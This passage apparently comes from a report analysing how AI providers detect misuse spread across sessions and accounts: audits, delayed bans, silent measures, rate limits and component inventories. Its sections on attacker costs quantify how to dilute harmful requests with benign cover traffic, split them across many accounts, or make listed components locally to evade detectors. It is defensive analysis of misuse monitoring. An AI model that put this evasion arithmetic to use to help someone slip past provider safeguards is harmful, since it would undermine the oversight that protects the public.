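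A provider can also audit accounts at random, whatever their scores, so attackers can't lower their chance of being picked by rewording their requests. But if a provider with a million accounts audits 1 percent of them each month, it reads 10,000 histories, and an attack that lasts a month has only a 1 percent chance of being among them. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, the audits reach about one attacker every ten months. This is a weak deterrent, and it exposes thousands of innocent people's conversations to review. Audits are more useful for measuring what the detector misses, since few other ways of finding missed attacks are independent of the detector.

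### Delays and rate limits

If a provider waits before it bans an account, or bans many accounts at once, the attacker can't easily tell which step led to the ban. Delay also gives investigators time to find related accounts. But the attack continues in the meantime. Livelsberger asked ChatGPT all his questions within about an hour, so a ban the following week would have come too late. Delay makes more sense for distillation, where each extra day adds little damage and a quick ban may only move the traffic elsewhere.

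Silent measures, such as giving a flagged user less detailed answers without telling them, reduce the harm while hiding the detector's decision. They are hard to justify to people flagged by mistake, who can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Attackers may also notice these measures by comparing the answers given to two accounts.

Rate limits restrict how much harmless traffic an attacker can use to hide harmful requests. By the $1.4\sqrt{n}$ estimate, an account that makes 20 requests a day can hide about 118 harmful ones in a year. Cutting the account to 10 a day takes away half of an honest customer's requests but lowers the number of harmful ones an attacker can hide only to about 83, a reduction of less than a third. Rate limits do more against attackers who want speed, like the espionage group that sent several requests per second. A limit on a sensitive subject would also burden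 fewer people than a limit on everything.

### Tracking what the attacker has obtained

The square-root law applies to detectors that weigh steps one at a time. It does not apply to an inventory of components like *Magnet*'s, because benign sessions remove nothing from the inventory. The evidence still weakens over time, since innocent users also collect components.

For the web developer in the earlier example, completing the set of three components within 20 sessions is rare enough to provide up to 7.0 nats of evidence. Completing it within 200 sessions provides at most 1.4 nats. Diluting the attack over ten times as many sessions cuts the inventory's evidence to a fifth, whereas it cuts the total evidence from normally distributed scores to about a seventh. The inventory also starts with far more evidence, which it collects from only three harmful sessions.

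An adaptive attacker can instead evade the list of components, either by reaching the same goal with parts that no expert has listed or by making a listed part with a local model. The second option fails if the experts list components that only a strong model can make, because the attacker then has to get them from a provider, where the inventory may record them. The choice of components may matter more than the rule for counting them.

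### What the attacker pays

Adapting a short attack takes very little effort. Seven harmful steps at 0.50 nats each are already more likely than not to escape the best possible detector at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate. If the attacker mixes in benign requests so that only one in ten is harmful, the attack takes 70 requests, which an ordinary account makes in three or four days.

Long attacks are harder to hide because the cover traffic has to grow with the square of the number of harmful steps. To hide 1,000 harmful steps in one account, an attacker would need about 525,000 requests. Sending them would take 72 years at 20 a day, or six days at one a second, but very few benign accounts send requests that fast, so the volume alone would attract attention. The attacker would also have to pay for all the requests, most of which would serve only as cover.

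Spreading the harmful steps across more accounts is cheaper than adding cover traffic. An attacker who stops at 14 harmful steps per account needs about 70 accounts to complete 1,000. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that each new account takes money and effort, may need a new means of payment or verification, and can create anomalies of its own. Stronger identity checks would make accounts more expensive, but 70 would still be trivial for the reseller that ran more than 20,000 at once. If the provider can link the accounts, splitting the steps among them no longer helps the attacker.

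Spreading a task out has a mixed effect on the quality of the result. In the experiments by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, splitting the refused questions into more pieces raised the share of correct answers, and the only drawback for the attacker was the extra queries. *Magnet*'s tests on agents suggest another possible drawback. Moving the subtasks from one prompt to separate sessions lowered the share of failures that were refusals and raised the share attributed to agents lacking something an earlier step should have provided. That second group includes every failure that was not a clear refusal, so it may also include ordinary mistakes.

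An attacker will go to this trouble only if the strong model offers more than a free one. On the BSD questions, GPT-5 offered no advantage to an attacker who already had Qwen3-235B. An attacker who does need the strong model has more reason to make the effort, but only until open-weight models, which are a few months behind, catch up.
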